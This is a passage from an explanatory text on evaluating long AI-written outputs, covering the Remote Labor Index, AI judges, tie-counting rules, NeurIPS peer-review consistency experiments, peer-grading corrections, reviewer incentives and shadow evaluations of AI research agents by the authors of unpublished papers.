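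Evaluators instead gave an overall verdict. Each one studied the brief and the professional's work, decided whether a "reasonable client" would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work, and wrote a justification. Their training videos and documents covered common AI failures and included an instruction to forgive the AI any minor flaw that the human work also had. Three evaluators judged each piece, and the majority decided. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass, and the best agent at launch reached 2.5%.

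Evaluations took only 11.4 minutes on average, far less than in *GDPval*, although the projects were much larger. Evaluators could stop as soon as they found a critical flaw, and flaws were easy to find because 17.6% of the AI's submissions had corrupted files and 35.7% were incomplete. Mazeika and colleagues expect grading to take longer as the work improves. Flaws in a well-written policy report are harder to spot than a corrupted file, so 11 minutes would be a poor estimate of the time needed to grade the water mains example.

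Evaluators agreed on 94.4% of these verdicts, but this is weak evidence of reliability because nearly all the work failed. Two people who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree 94.2% of the time. The researchers provided better evidence by re-examining every piece of work that evaluators had accepted. Two of them also judged 50 randomly chosen projects afresh and found no wrongful rejections. That result is still consistent with a wrongful rejection rate of up to 5.8%, more than twice the best automation rate.

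Evaluators in the same project also compared agents in pairs, first on which piece of work came closer to acceptance and then on overall quality, which counted only if both pieces were acceptable. These comparisons took 17.4 minutes, and agreement was 56.9%, compared with 33% for guessing among three equally common answers. The 56.9% agreement is much lower than 94.4%, but it is stronger evidence that evaluators could tell pieces of work apart.

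The agents scored between 411 and 509 on an Elo scale fitted to the results, with the professionals fixed at 1,000. These scores imply that the top agent would beat the bottom one 64% of the time, a difference that is hard to see in their acceptance rates of 2.5% and 0.8%. The scale is only approximate, however. A score of 509 implies that the top agent would beat the professional in about one comparison in 18, but evaluators judged its work at least as good as the professional's in only one project in 40.

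Newer models do much better against the acceptance bar. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports acceptance rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5, although these models also had better tools and more time than the first agents. The organisation also built an AI judge to automate the grading, and set its threshold so that it accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier models, as people had. The judge rated the newer models well above the older ones, as people did, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, two to three times as much as people did. An organiser could have used this judge to rank models, but not to estimate how much work a client would accept.

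To pass, work must satisfy the brief "as well as" the professional's version and also be acceptable to a client. This leaves no obvious category for work that is acceptable but slightly worse than the professional's, and the second look at GPT-5's losses in *GDPval* suggests that such work is common. An organiser should choose one standard or the other. Most clients care more about whether they can use the work than whether somebody else would have done it better.

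### Order, layout and ties

Reading order can affect any comparison. A grader who learns what a break rate is from the first report on water mains may find the second report clearer than it is, or merely repetitive. Mazeika and colleagues put each pair in random order, and *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which compares models with professionals on *GDPval* tasks, balances positions even though its judge is a model.

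Balancing the reading order also lets the organiser measure its effect. Suppose report A wins 70% of comparisons when graders read it first and 50% when they read it second. On the Bradley-Terry scale, those rates correspond to gaps of 0.85 and 0. Half the difference, about 0.42, is the advantage of being read first. The average, also about 0.42, is A's real lead, which corresponds to winning 60% of the time. These estimates require many comparisons. If a single person compares two reports once, choosing the order at random makes the procedure fair but leaves any order effect in the verdict.

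Layout is harder to deal with. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the file names but left the contents alone, so graders may still have recognised some models. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Layout also influenced who won. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and its win rate rose by five percentage points when the researchers told it to inspect its files before submitting them. (The same instructions asked for accuracy and brevity, so formatting may not explain the whole gain.)

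Hwang and colleagues took the opposite approach and converted all the reports to one format. They suspect that experts marked Elicit down partly because the conversion changed how Elicit presents its reports. A uniform format makes sense for plain prose, but removing maps and cost tables from a report that depends on them changes the work that graders are supposed to judge. Neither approach addresses graders' tendency to favor long, fluent reports.

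How ties are counted can change a result even if the grades stay the same. Brand and Burnham list one version of GPT-5.2 with 60% wins and 14% ties in *GDPval*, and another with 50% wins and 21% ties.

| How ties count | GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| As losses | 60% | 50% |
| As half a win | 67% | 60.5% |
| As wins | 74% | 71% |

The lead is ten points under the first rule and three under the last. Counting ties as wins is reasonable for judging whether the model is at least as good as a professional, but misleading for judging which model is better.

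Agreement figures also depend on how ties are counted. *GDPval* reports 71% agreement between experts, giving half credit when one grader declares a tie and the other doesn't. The *Remote Labor Index* reports 56.9%, but gives no credit in those cases. Its evaluators chose opposite winners only 5.9% of the time, so with the same half credit their agreement would be about 75%, higher than in *GDPval*.

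It also helps to ask graders who declare a tie whether they found the two reports equally good or equally useless, or could not decide between them.

### A form for the water-mains report

The council has one report and one decision to make, so it should ask for a verdict with written reasons. It couldn't tell from a score of seven what to do, and it has nothing to compare the report with. It could ask graders, "Would you advise a reasonable council to act on this recommendation, given this report?" Three answers would be enough: yes, yes after specific corrections, and no. If the city has a consultant's earlier report that served it well, graders can read that first to see what standard the council expects and which minor flaws it tolerates. Judging by the time graders needed in *GDPval*, the council should allow closer to two hours than the 20 minutes a single reading takes.

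If three models have each written a report, graders should decide whether each report is good enough to use before they rank them. Otherwise the council may be given the top-ranked report when it shouldn't use any of the three. With three graders, the organiser can assign the reading orders ABC, BCA and CAB, so that each report is read first, second and third once.

A developer comparing two models across several hundred policy questions should use pairwise comparisons, with balanced order and a rule for ties set in advance. It should also collect accept-or-reject verdicts on a sample of the reports. If most reports above a certain strength pass and most below it fail, that strength is the approximate threshold for acceptance. The developer will need fresh verdicts for each new model, because a model that writes better may win more comparisons without giving sounder advice.

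## Running a peer review of long outputs

If the council asks three people for a verdict on the water-mains report, it must still turn three opinions into one decision. Journals and scientific conferences do this through peer review. Several people who know the subject each read the whole work and write a review, the author replies, the reviewers discuss their differences, and an editor decides whether to accept the work. This suits work that cannot be split into parts, because every reviewer judges the whole text and the editor can weigh their reasons as well as count their verdicts.

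### What each step adds

The editor first chooses the reviewers. For the water mains she might pick an engineer, an economist and someone who has managed a water utility, so that at least one of them can challenge each part of the argument. A fault that none of the three can recognise will probably be missed at every later step too. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how the growth of AI conferences has made it harder to match papers with suitable reviewers. The conferences now rely on software to do the matching, and people with little experience or knowledge of the topic end up writing reviews. The editor also has to leave out anyone with a stake in the outcome, such as an engineer whose firm hopes to lay the new pipes.

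The reviewers then write their reviews without seeing one another's, so the editor has several separate chances to learn of a fault. But a review can look more thorough than it was. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the review form for the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers had to provide a written review, a score from 1 to 10 and their confidence from 1 to 5. A confidence of 3 meant "fairly confident", but also that the reviewer hadn't carefully checked the mathematics or other details. Three reviews with that rating may therefore include no careful check of these details. Lateness is another warning sign. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports evidence that reviews received after the conference's 2014 deadline were shorter, less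 confident and more generous.

The author's reply can clear up misunderstandings. If a reviewer complains that the report ignores lead pipes, the author can point to the page that discusses them. An organiser can ask a model to reply to reviews of its own report, but the model may concede unsound objections as readily as sound ones, or bring in new evidence that somebody then has to check. If the council will receive the report without the reply, graders shouldn't credit the report for answers that appear only in the reply.

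During the discussion, a reviewer who has found an error can show it to the others. But a confident reviewer can also talk the others out of a correct objection, so the editor should keep the original reviews.

At NeurIPS 2021, two separate committees scored the same papers. Their average scores had a correlation of 0.575 before the reply and discussion and 0.586 after, so the two steps together hardly made the committees more consistent. They may still have corrected some errors. Some authors also wrote detailed replies only to the committee that had given the higher scores, which could have pushed the two committees apart.

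Finally, the editor decides. She can let one well-documented fatal flaw outweigh two favourable reviews, which an average of the scores can't do. But this makes the outcome depend on one person's judgement. NeurIPS limits this risk by requiring the area chair, who makes the decision, to explain it, especially if it departs from the reviews, and by having senior chairs compare decisions across area chairs. For a single report, the simplest safeguard is for the editor to read all 6,000 words herself.

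### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS has twice measured how much a decision depends on who reviews the paper. In 2014, the programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, divided the reviewers at random into two committees, and both judged the same set of papers, about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions. Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with a separate random split for each paper. The 2021 committees didn't know that another group was judging the same paper, but the paper's authors did and had to answer each set of reviews independently.

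| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share of split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

So if the conference had repeated its reviews with other reviewers, about half the accepted papers would have been different. The 2014 sample was small, and Cortes and Lawrence put the plausible range for that year at about 38% to 62%. The 580 papers in the 2021 column include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without these, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers, but the share of accepted papers that would be different stays the same.

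These figures are poor, but clearly better than chance. Two committees that accepted papers at random, at the 2021 rate, would have disagreed on 35% of them, and each would have rejected 77% of the papers the other accepted. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.33 for 2014 and 0.34 for 2021. In 2021 a paper had a 49% chance of acceptance by one committee if the other had accepted it, and a 15% chance if the other had rejected it.

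About half the accepted papers can change from one committee to another even if all committees agree on the clearly good and clearly bad ones. Suppose that, out of 100 papers, every committee would accept the same 5 and reject the same 50, and that each of the other 45, which are near the threshold, has a 40% chance of acceptance with any committee. A committee then accepts 23 papers on average. Two committees disagree on about 22 papers, and the second rejects 47% of those the first accepted, which is close to what happened at NeurIPS.

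The chairs' own accounts support this explanation for many of the real splits. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed chairs the other committee's reviews and asked what had happened. In 48% of the answers, the chair said the paper was borderline. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee had been right. The answers covered only 99 of the 203 split decisions, and the chairs who replied may have been the more diligent ones. Separately from the survey, chairs had marked some decisions as ones that could move up or down a level. If these near misses count as agreement, the share of split decisions falls from 23.0% to 16.0%.

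But some splits were more serious. Sometimes one committee found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. On 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous. So even if three reviewers all approve the water-mains report, three others might all reject it.

### Better at rejecting than at choosing the best

The committees agreed less as the standard rose. NeurIPS selects a few accepted papers for talks and other special attention. In 2021, one committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers and the other picked 25, with only 3 in common, which is just 8% better than random choice. These selections also depend on how widely a paper might interest the audience, so they are more subjective than acceptance decisions. Even so, peer review will probably be more dependable for discarding poor reports than for finding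 the best one in fifty.

Cortes and Lawrence reached a similar view by looking up citations seven years later. Among the 414 papers the conference accepted in 2014, review scores had no detectable correlation with citations (0.05, standard error 0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, the correlation was 0.22. Accepted papers all scored fairly well, and a narrow range of scores lowers any correlation, so the first result doesn't prove that reviewers couldn't tell good papers from excellent ones. Citations also reflect fashion, not just quality. But one rejected paper collected more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

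Reviewers were also inconsistent about rare problems. In 2021, one set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers for ethical review and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of less than one paper on average, so the flags did contain some information. If even one reviewer raises a rare and serious concern, such as a possible health risk in a report on drinking water, the organiser should investigate.

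### Correcting for strict and lenient reviewers

Some of the disagreement comes from reviewers using the scale differently. To separate this from other causes, Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 score into the quality all reviewers would recognise, the reviewer's general strictness or leniency, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. The variances (how widely each part spreads) were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Strictness accounted for only about 9% of the variation, and about half of the rest was opinion that other reviewers didn't share.

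If those opinions were independent, average scores from two committees of three should correlate at about 0.75, because averaging cancels much of the opinion. The actual correlation was 0.55. (Cortes and Lawrence compare this with a prediction of 0.50, but their model implies that figure for two single reviewers.) The shortfall suggests that reviewers agreed more with others on their own committee than with the other committee, perhaps because they had discussed the papers.

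Strictness is a bigger problem in peer grading, where students mark one another's work. Piech, Do and colleagues (2013), in *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs*, used a very similar model:

grade = quality of the work + grader's bias + noise

A grader's bias is how far they usually mark above or below other graders. It has to be estimated together with the true quality of the work, because each estimate depends on the other. A computer can start with rough guesses for both and improve them in turn until they barely change. This only works if the graders have marked some of the same work.

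For the water-mains report, suppose the organiser already knows from other reports that the utility manager marks 1.5 points lower than her colleagues.

| Reviewer | Score | Known severity | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Economist | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Utility manager | 4 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Average | 5.67 | | 6.17 |

If the pass mark is 6, the correction turns a fail into a pass, so the organiser needs to be confident in the 1.5-point estimate of the manager's severity. Suppose the estimate comes from four earlier reports, on which the gap between her scores and her colleagues' had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Its standard error is then 0.75 points, which adds an uncertainty of 0.25 points to the average of the three scores, more than the 0.17 points by which the report passes. The manager may also have given a low score because she noticed that the cost section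 omits road repairs, so the editor should read her review before adjusting her score.

Piech and colleagues tested their model on 63,199 grades from two runs of an online design course. For a few submissions they had about 160 grades each, and they treated the average of these as the true grade. They then checked how well four grades predicted it. Taking the median of the four gave a typical error of 7.95 percentage points in the first run and 6.43 in the second. Correcting for graders' bias and reliability reduced these errors to 5.30 and 4.73. The researchers report the second reduction as 31%, but these figures give 26%. Bias correction alone produced about 95% of the improvement.

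Graders' biases on one assignment correlated at only 0.33 with their biases on the next, so how harshly someone grades reports on pensions may not predict well how harshly they grade reports on water mains. Tests with simulated grades suggested that estimating each grader's reliability helps noticeably only when each person grades more than ten pieces. Trained oversight raters' grades are therefore much easier to correct than crowd graders' grades, because a rater may have graded 200 reports and a crowd grader only two.

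### Errors that all the reviewers share

*Peer Grading in a Course on Algorithms and Data Structures* (Sajjadi, Alamgir and von Luxburg, 2015) found no benefit from statistically correcting peer grades. At the University of Hamburg, 219 students graded one another's exercises, usually with about six grades for each solution, and teaching assistants graded everything as well. None of the statistical methods predicted the assistants' grades satisfactorily better than the plain average of the students' grades did, although the same kinds of model had worked very well in simulations with artificial grades.

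The explanation is probably that many students missed the same errors. Students gave moderate or high marks to some solutions that the assistants scored at zero, typically for this reason. If all six graders overlook a mistake, their grades look like six correct grades for a good solution. Piech's test couldn't reveal this problem because it treated the students' consensus as the truth. The courses also differed, since a design has no single right answer and an algorithm can be wrong. The water-mains report is like a design in some ways and an algorithm in others, but a contradiction between its costs and its recommendation is more like a wrong algorithm.

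The design course also compared students' grades with staff grades (Kulkarni, Koh and colleagues, 2013, *Peer and Self Assessment in Massive Online Classes*). Students first practised on work that staff had graded, until their grades came close to the staff grades or they had graded five pieces. Each student then graded five classmates' submissions, one of which staff had secretly graded. The median student grade fell within 10 percentage points of the staff grade for 56.9% of submissions in the first run of the course and 65.5% in the second, after staff had improved the rubrics.

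Staff grades were an imperfect standard. When three staff members independently graded the same 50 submissions, all three grades were within 10 points of the final grade only 42% of the time. Going from 5 to 101 student graders raised the share of grades close to the staff grade by only 8.1 percentage points. If random slips had caused most of the gap, 101 graders would have closed nearly all of it. Evidently, students and staff had somewhat different ideas of good work, or students shared misunderstandings that adding more of them couldn't remove.

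Simple feedback helped a little. In an experiment with 756 students, some were told whether the last grade they gave was too high, too low or about right. The error of the median grade was 6.77% in this group and 7.74% among students who got no feedback. Students couldn't see whose work they were grading, but they still marked work from their own country 3.6% higher than other work. They may have favoured their compatriots or better understood designs for their own surroundings. A local reviewer could like the water-mains report for either reason.

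### Reviewers who compete with the people they judge

Peer reviewers sometimes compete with the people whose work they review. Kotturi, Kahng and colleagues studied this problem in *HirePeer*, which looks at hiring where applicants for a freelance job would rank one another's applications. In their first experiment, 170 workers on Mechanical Turk corrected a product review and then ranked it against others. The corrected review's true rank, based on readers' votes, was sixth, and workers would earn a bonus if it finished in the top five. Workers whose instructions mentioned no safeguard against self-promotion ranked their own review about 30% too high on average.

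One remedy is an impartial method, which combines the rankings so that nobody's ranking can affect their own place. To do this, it has to ignore some of the judgements. Workers also have to know about it. When the instructions explained that a worker's ranking couldn't change the place of their own review, the exaggeration fell to about 10%. Telling workers that an algorithm would stop them from cheating made no clear difference.

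In a second experiment, workers wrote advice for newcomers to the platform and compared pairs of pieces by other people. Kotturi and colleagues checked the resulting rankings against the majority view of workers with nothing to gain. By this measure, ordinary ranking was 96.6% accurate and the best impartial method was 88.8% accurate. The impartial method lost some accuracy by ignoring judgements. Workers who heard about it were also more likely to think that their effort had no effect on their own result, so they may have taken less care.

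The high score for ordinary ranking doesn't show that competition is harmless, because workers in this experiment compared only other people's advice and had no direct way to promote their own. Impartial methods don't stop friends from promoting one another. An organiser who can find reviewers with nothing at stake should use them, even if the competitors know the subject better.

### Trusted workers as reviewers

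Having the best workers check the rest is cheaper than getting three reviews of everything. Haas, Ansel and colleagues (2015) developed this approach in *Argonaut* for macrotasks, where majority votes don't work. Trusted workers review others' work, and some work goes through more than one level of review. Statistical models help decide whom to trust as a reviewer and which work most needs checking.

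In a large data-processing operation, Haas and colleagues found up to 118% more errors this way than by checking work at random, or as many as 218 errors for every 100 found by random checks. Marcus (2015), a co-author, mentions in a blog post also titled *Argonaut* that the system had been used for over half a million hours of work.

Most of this work was structured data extraction, which means copying information from documents into fixed fields. A reviewer can check an extracted price against the original document, but has no similar source for checking a recommendation on water mains. Concentrating review where it will find the most problems should still work for long outputs. A developer with 500 policy reports could send domain experts the ones its raters expect to be weak. It should also send some chosen at random, because a persuasive report with a hidden contradiction won't look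 weak to raters who miss it.

### Paying reviewers without an answer key

A reviewer who is paid per report may be tempted not to read it, and for most policy reports the organiser has no right answer to check the verdict against. Peer prediction schemes address this by paying each reviewer according to how their verdict compares with another reviewer's verdict on the same work. If the other reviewers read carefully and answer honestly, reading carefully is the best way to predict their verdicts, so nobody gains by lying. Economists call such a stable pattern an equilibrium.

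However, other patterns are also stable. Suppose half of a large set of reports are good, a careful reader judges a report correctly 80% of the time, and two reviewers each get $10 when their verdicts match. If both read carefully, their verdicts match 68% of the time and each earns an average of $6.80 a report. If both accept every report without reading it, their verdicts always match and each earns $10 a report.

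A better scheme pays reviewers for how much more often their verdicts match on the same report than on different reports. Reviewers who accept everything now earn nothing, because their verdicts match equally often in both cases. Careful readers match on 68% of shared reports and 50% of unrelated ones, so at the same rate of pay they earn $1.80. But if half the reports contain a map and both reviewers accept exactly those, they match on every shared report and half of the unrelated ones, and earn $5.00 for only checking for a map. The scheme would also reward reviewers who never planned together but all found it natural to accept reports with a fluent summary.

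The organiser can break this pattern by sometimes checking a verdict against a trusted evaluator's. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) compares peer prediction with a simpler scheme, which pays evaluators for agreeing with the trusted evaluator on a random sample of work and pays them unconditionally for the rest. The paper shows that the simpler scheme gives stronger guarantees of honest effort than a large set of peer-prediction schemes, and needs fewer trusted evaluations. This is a mathematical result about incentives, and it assumes that the evaluators are unbiased.

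Long reports make the simple scheme expensive as well. Suppose careful reading takes a reviewer two hours, worth $60, and raises the chance of matching the trusted evaluator from 50% to 80%. If the organiser checks one report in ten, reading raises the chance of keeping a bonus by only 3 percentage points, so the bonus has to exceed $2,000 for reading to pay. If the organiser also asks for written reasons, and someone who hasn't read the report could pass a check only 10% of the time, a bonus of about $860 would be enough. No organiser will offer a crowd grader that much for one report, but a trained rater with a steady job already risks losing several thousand dollars by failing repeated checks.

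### AI-written papers in blind review

Some developers have used peer review to test whether AI systems can do research. In blind review, the reviewers don't know whether a person or an AI wrote a paper, so they hold it to the same standard either way.

Kirgis and colleagues describe two such tests. The company Sakana sent three papers by its system AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand. Another company, Intology, reported that ACL 2025, a conference on language technology, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi for the main proceedings. People helped prepare that paper and answer the reviewers, so its acceptance isn't a test of the system alone.

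An acceptance shows that a paper persuaded one set of reviewers, but the NeurIPS experiments suggest that another set might easily have rejected it. Kirgis and colleagues add that a reviewer with a few hours and no stake in the question may not establish whether a finding is correct, new and useful. They also point out that AI systems can produce papers cheaply, so a developer can submit many and announce only the ones that are accepted.

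If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance and the decisions are independent, a developer who submits ten papers has a 65% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.9^10). With twenty papers, the chance is 88%. Someone who hears only about the acceptance can't tell whether the developer's system produced ten papers with a 10% chance each or a single paper with a 65% chance.

Sakana's test avoids part of this problem because the number of submissions is public. But one success in three attempts is compatible with a long-run success rate from about 1% to 91%. A developer who wants stronger evidence should announce in advance how many papers it will submit and how it will choose them, then publish every decision. If people pick the ten most promising drafts out of a hundred, the acceptance rate partly measures their judgement.

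Even a full record of decisions would not show whether the reviewers knew enough to judge the papers. Kirgis and colleagues therefore propose shadow evaluations, in which researchers who have spent months on a question grade an AI system's attempt to answer it.

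## Having the person who posed the question grade the answer

Some of the worst faults in a long report are omissions, which a reviewer can't notice without knowing what belongs there. Suppose a planner at a water utility has spent six months working out whether her city should replace its mains. She knows about an old leak survey that contradicts the repair log, so she will notice if a report ignores it. An outside engineer who spends an afternoon reviewing the report may never learn that the survey exists. The planner has also tried several approaches that looked promising but failed, and she will recognise them if the report uses them.

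In *Practical Use of Advanced AI Frameworks on Real-Life Scientific Problems*, Gulluoglu, Baby and colleagues (2026) asked Kosmos, an autonomous research system, why some patients with inflammatory diseases don't respond to treatment, a question they study themselves. After about eight hours, Kosmos returned a polished report that claimed several major discoveries. But it had missed two highly relevant datasets, in a field where many datasets cover only tens of patients. It had also treated two other datasets as independent, although they came from the same research group and were nearly identical. Someone who didn't know the data could hardly have found either fault by reading the report.

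Kirgis and colleagues designed shadow evaluations to draw on this kind of knowledge. They give an AI agent the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet, then have the paper's authors grade the result as if they were reviewing it for a conference. The authors posed the question and spent months answering it. Conference reviewers have much less time, and their verdicts depend heavily on who reviews the paper. Because the paper isn't public, the agent can't find the authors' answer online or have learned it in training. Lee and colleagues also held AI papers to a standard that scientists had set, but had a model grade every submission.

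### Two unpublished papers

Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute supplied one about the "personas" of language models, meaning stable traits such as formality or caution. The question was whether researchers can measure and control these traits by changing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training.

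Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto supplied the other question, about models that make predictions from tables of data. Such a model gives no warning when new data make it less accurate. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but not when the data change harmlessly, and that exploits something particular to this kind of model.

The owners wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and advised on how much computing a serious attempt would need. Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 in API credits to run the model, further credits for experiments, and web access. The sixth day was an extension, because the agents were still rejecting their papers in their own reviews at the original deadline. The researchers also fixed a software fault and asked for a more readable rewrite, but gave no help specific to either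 question.

The owners rejected both papers.

| | Personas | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Nguyen mainly objected to the reasoning in the alarm paper. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none made a useful alarm, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this "a huge leap". The paper then proposed a general-purpose alarm but gave conflicting descriptions of it. Nguyen recognised one description as an earlier method and the other as part of a different earlier method. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data but only 0.60 on real ones.

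Africa thought the agent had hand-picked its five main traits, and its results didn't extend to a set of ten. The agent had trained models on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it, which may be circular. Africa also found the training texts small and poorly justified, and the prose so hedged that it often obscured what the agent had done.

Both owners were impressed by the literature reviews and by the agents' ability to run hundreds of hours of experiments. They also thought the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches. But the agents dropped ideas after small, weak tests. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half their API credits unspent.

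### What the agents' own reviews caught

Each agent could send its draft to a separate reviewer, a copy of the model that saw only the draft and a NeurIPS review form. The reviewer did not accept a draft in any round of revision. Kirgis and colleagues put the number of rounds at fifteen in one place and "dozens" in another. The reviewer's final reviews overlapped a good deal with the owners' criticisms.

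| Owner's criticism | Agent's final self-review |
|---|---|
| The traits looked hand-picked | They were hand-picked and made the test as easy as possible |
| The measure of traits may be circular | A fixed word list may measure the topic instead of the trait |
| Hedging obscured the findings | One hedged passage ran to 40 lines |
| A few failed signals don't prove that none can work | Six failed statistics don't prove it |
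| The alarm repeated two earlier methods | The method was off the shelf and mostly confirmed what people expected |

The agents made poor use of these reviews. The self-reviews listed the decisive faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave all of them similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have rethought the experiments. They also relied too much on an outside AI reviewing tool that recommended accepting early drafts.

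A reviewer with no paper of its own to defend found many of the same faults, which makes the owners' rejections more credible but weakens the case that only an owner could have found them. The owners' months of work seem to have helped more in judging which faults were fatal than in finding them. Nguyen could also name the earlier methods and confirm from his own experience that the failed signals don't work.

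The self-reviews were milder, mostly "weak reject", and Kirgis and colleagues conclude that they were too lenient. That's plausible, but the same gap would appear if the owners were too harsh. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the rejections also don't show that the AI reviewer can judge research, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well on these two papers.

### A second model

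The agents' software might have caused the failures, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm experiment on the same budgets with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. This agent also ran experiments that were too small, contributed nothing new and submitted badly formatted figures. However, it found and used a real dataset that had changed over time, while the earlier agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes.

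It managed its budget badly in a different way, so the two agents failed partly for different reasons. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. The rerun makes it less likely that one model or one piece of software explains the result, but it covers only one of the two questions. Kirgis and colleagues describe its failures but give no scores from the question's owners, so it adds more evidence about the models than about owners as graders.

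### Published papers with other graders

Ahmed, Amale and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *Real science is harder than benchmarks*, which Kirgis and colleagues cite as concurrent work. Specialised AI research systems wrote full papers on topics including drug-discovery data and agent-based modelling (simulating many interacting individuals), and domain experts compared each paper with an original study. The original studies were already published, and the experts had not written them.

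According to a summary by Gulluoglu and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with that study, none of the five systems matched the scope or depth of the original work, and the same system gave different results when run again. The experts also found severe hallucinations, major gaps in the literature reviews and overconfident conclusions.

Published papers are much easier to find than unpublished ones with willing authors, and graders who didn't write the original have less reason to defend it. But the AI may already know the answer or find it online. The graders may also treat the original as an answer key and mark down a sound paper that used a different approach. The broad agreement between the two studies suggests that owners' bias doesn't fully explain the poor grades, though the systems and subjects were too different for a direct comparison.

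Neither design works if the AI chooses its own question. In *Closing the Empirical Loop*, AI agents developed three studies of human cognition themselves, so there was no original paper to compare them with and no human questioner to grade them. The researchers instead used a structured expert review modelled on peer review.

### Can owners judge fairly?

The owners in the study by Kirgis and colleagues knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher. The researchers reply that both papers were unambiguously poor. This is convincing for the overall verdict, since a few failed attempts clearly don't prove a method impossible, and both papers also broke the conference's page limit. It is less convincing for the exact scores, because knowing about the AI could easily turn a "reject" into a "strong reject".

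The researchers also published the owners' reviews and invited other experts to judge the AI's papers. Judgments from other experts would be a good check, but when the study came out, the researchers could release only one of the two AI papers because the original paper on the alarm question was still unpublished.

Owners may also prefer their own approach. Alongside his review, Africa noted that the AI's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which was partly to create a space of traits that developers could search when training future personas. The agent's brief didn't mention this aim. Africa marked the comment as something he wouldn't put in a review, and he gave the AI's paper 3 out of 4 for originality, so he was evidently trying to judge it fairly.

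One criticism he did include is harder to assess. He wrote that the paper didn't show what changing a model's weights was good for, because the results were no better than a rival method's once the two were matched for capacity. But the brief had required the agent to work with weights. A NeurIPS reviewer can reasonably ask about usefulness, and the finding may be uninteresting. It was also unwelcome news for him, because his own paper relied on weights, and we can't tell from the review alone whether that affected his judgement.

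Knowing the answer can distort a grade too. An owner who has spent months on the question may find a correct result obvious because they already discovered it, even if nobody has published it. Nguyen already knew that the agent's signals didn't work, but another researcher might have been glad to learn it. An owner may also be too generous to a report that reaches their own conclusion.

The owners who graded the papers were also co-authors of the study, and one of the alarm paper's authors belonged to the core team that ran the study. Africa and Voudouris had predicted the outcome in a survey beforehand. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly without human help. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this, and they included collaborators with other views, who disagreed about why the agents failed. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to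 trust the interpretation, but it doesn't remove the bias, and independent graders would be better.

Finally, six days may have been too short for questions that took the owners months. The researchers reply that the owners mostly criticised the agents' judgement and that the two main runs left money unspent. This reply is good for those runs but weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran out of money. Nobody tested whether a skilled person could have produced an acceptable paper in six days.

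### What two rejections can show

Before the experiment, the twelve people surveyed gave a median estimate of 30% that the owners would score a paper as at least a weak accept. If that estimate was right and the two results were independent, both papers would fail 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). Even with a 50% chance of success, both would fail 25% of the time. So two rejections are weak evidence of how often such agents fail.

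According to the owners, the agents could run experiments and review literature, but they drew conclusions from weak tests and didn't rethink a failing approach. Both main runs and the rerun had these problems, which suggests they weren't accidents. But the evidence covers only two machine learning questions and two models from mid-2026. Agents may do better with newer models or on questions that require less originality.

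The study shows that owners can write detailed, specific reviews, though reviewing each paper takes days. It can't show whether they would recognise a good answer, because they never saw one. Each paper also received only one review from its owners, so we don't know whether another co-author would have given the same score. And without blind reviews of the same papers, we can't tell how much the owners' extra knowledge changed the verdict.

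### Checks on the owner's grade

The easiest check is to have the question's owner write down, before reading any reports, what an acceptable answer must achieve, what evidence it needs, and which conclusions other than her own she would accept. If she later rejects a report for failing to do something that isn't on her list, the organiser can ask why. Sometimes she'll have a good reason, because she can't foresee every fault. The organiser should keep the original list and record any changes to it.

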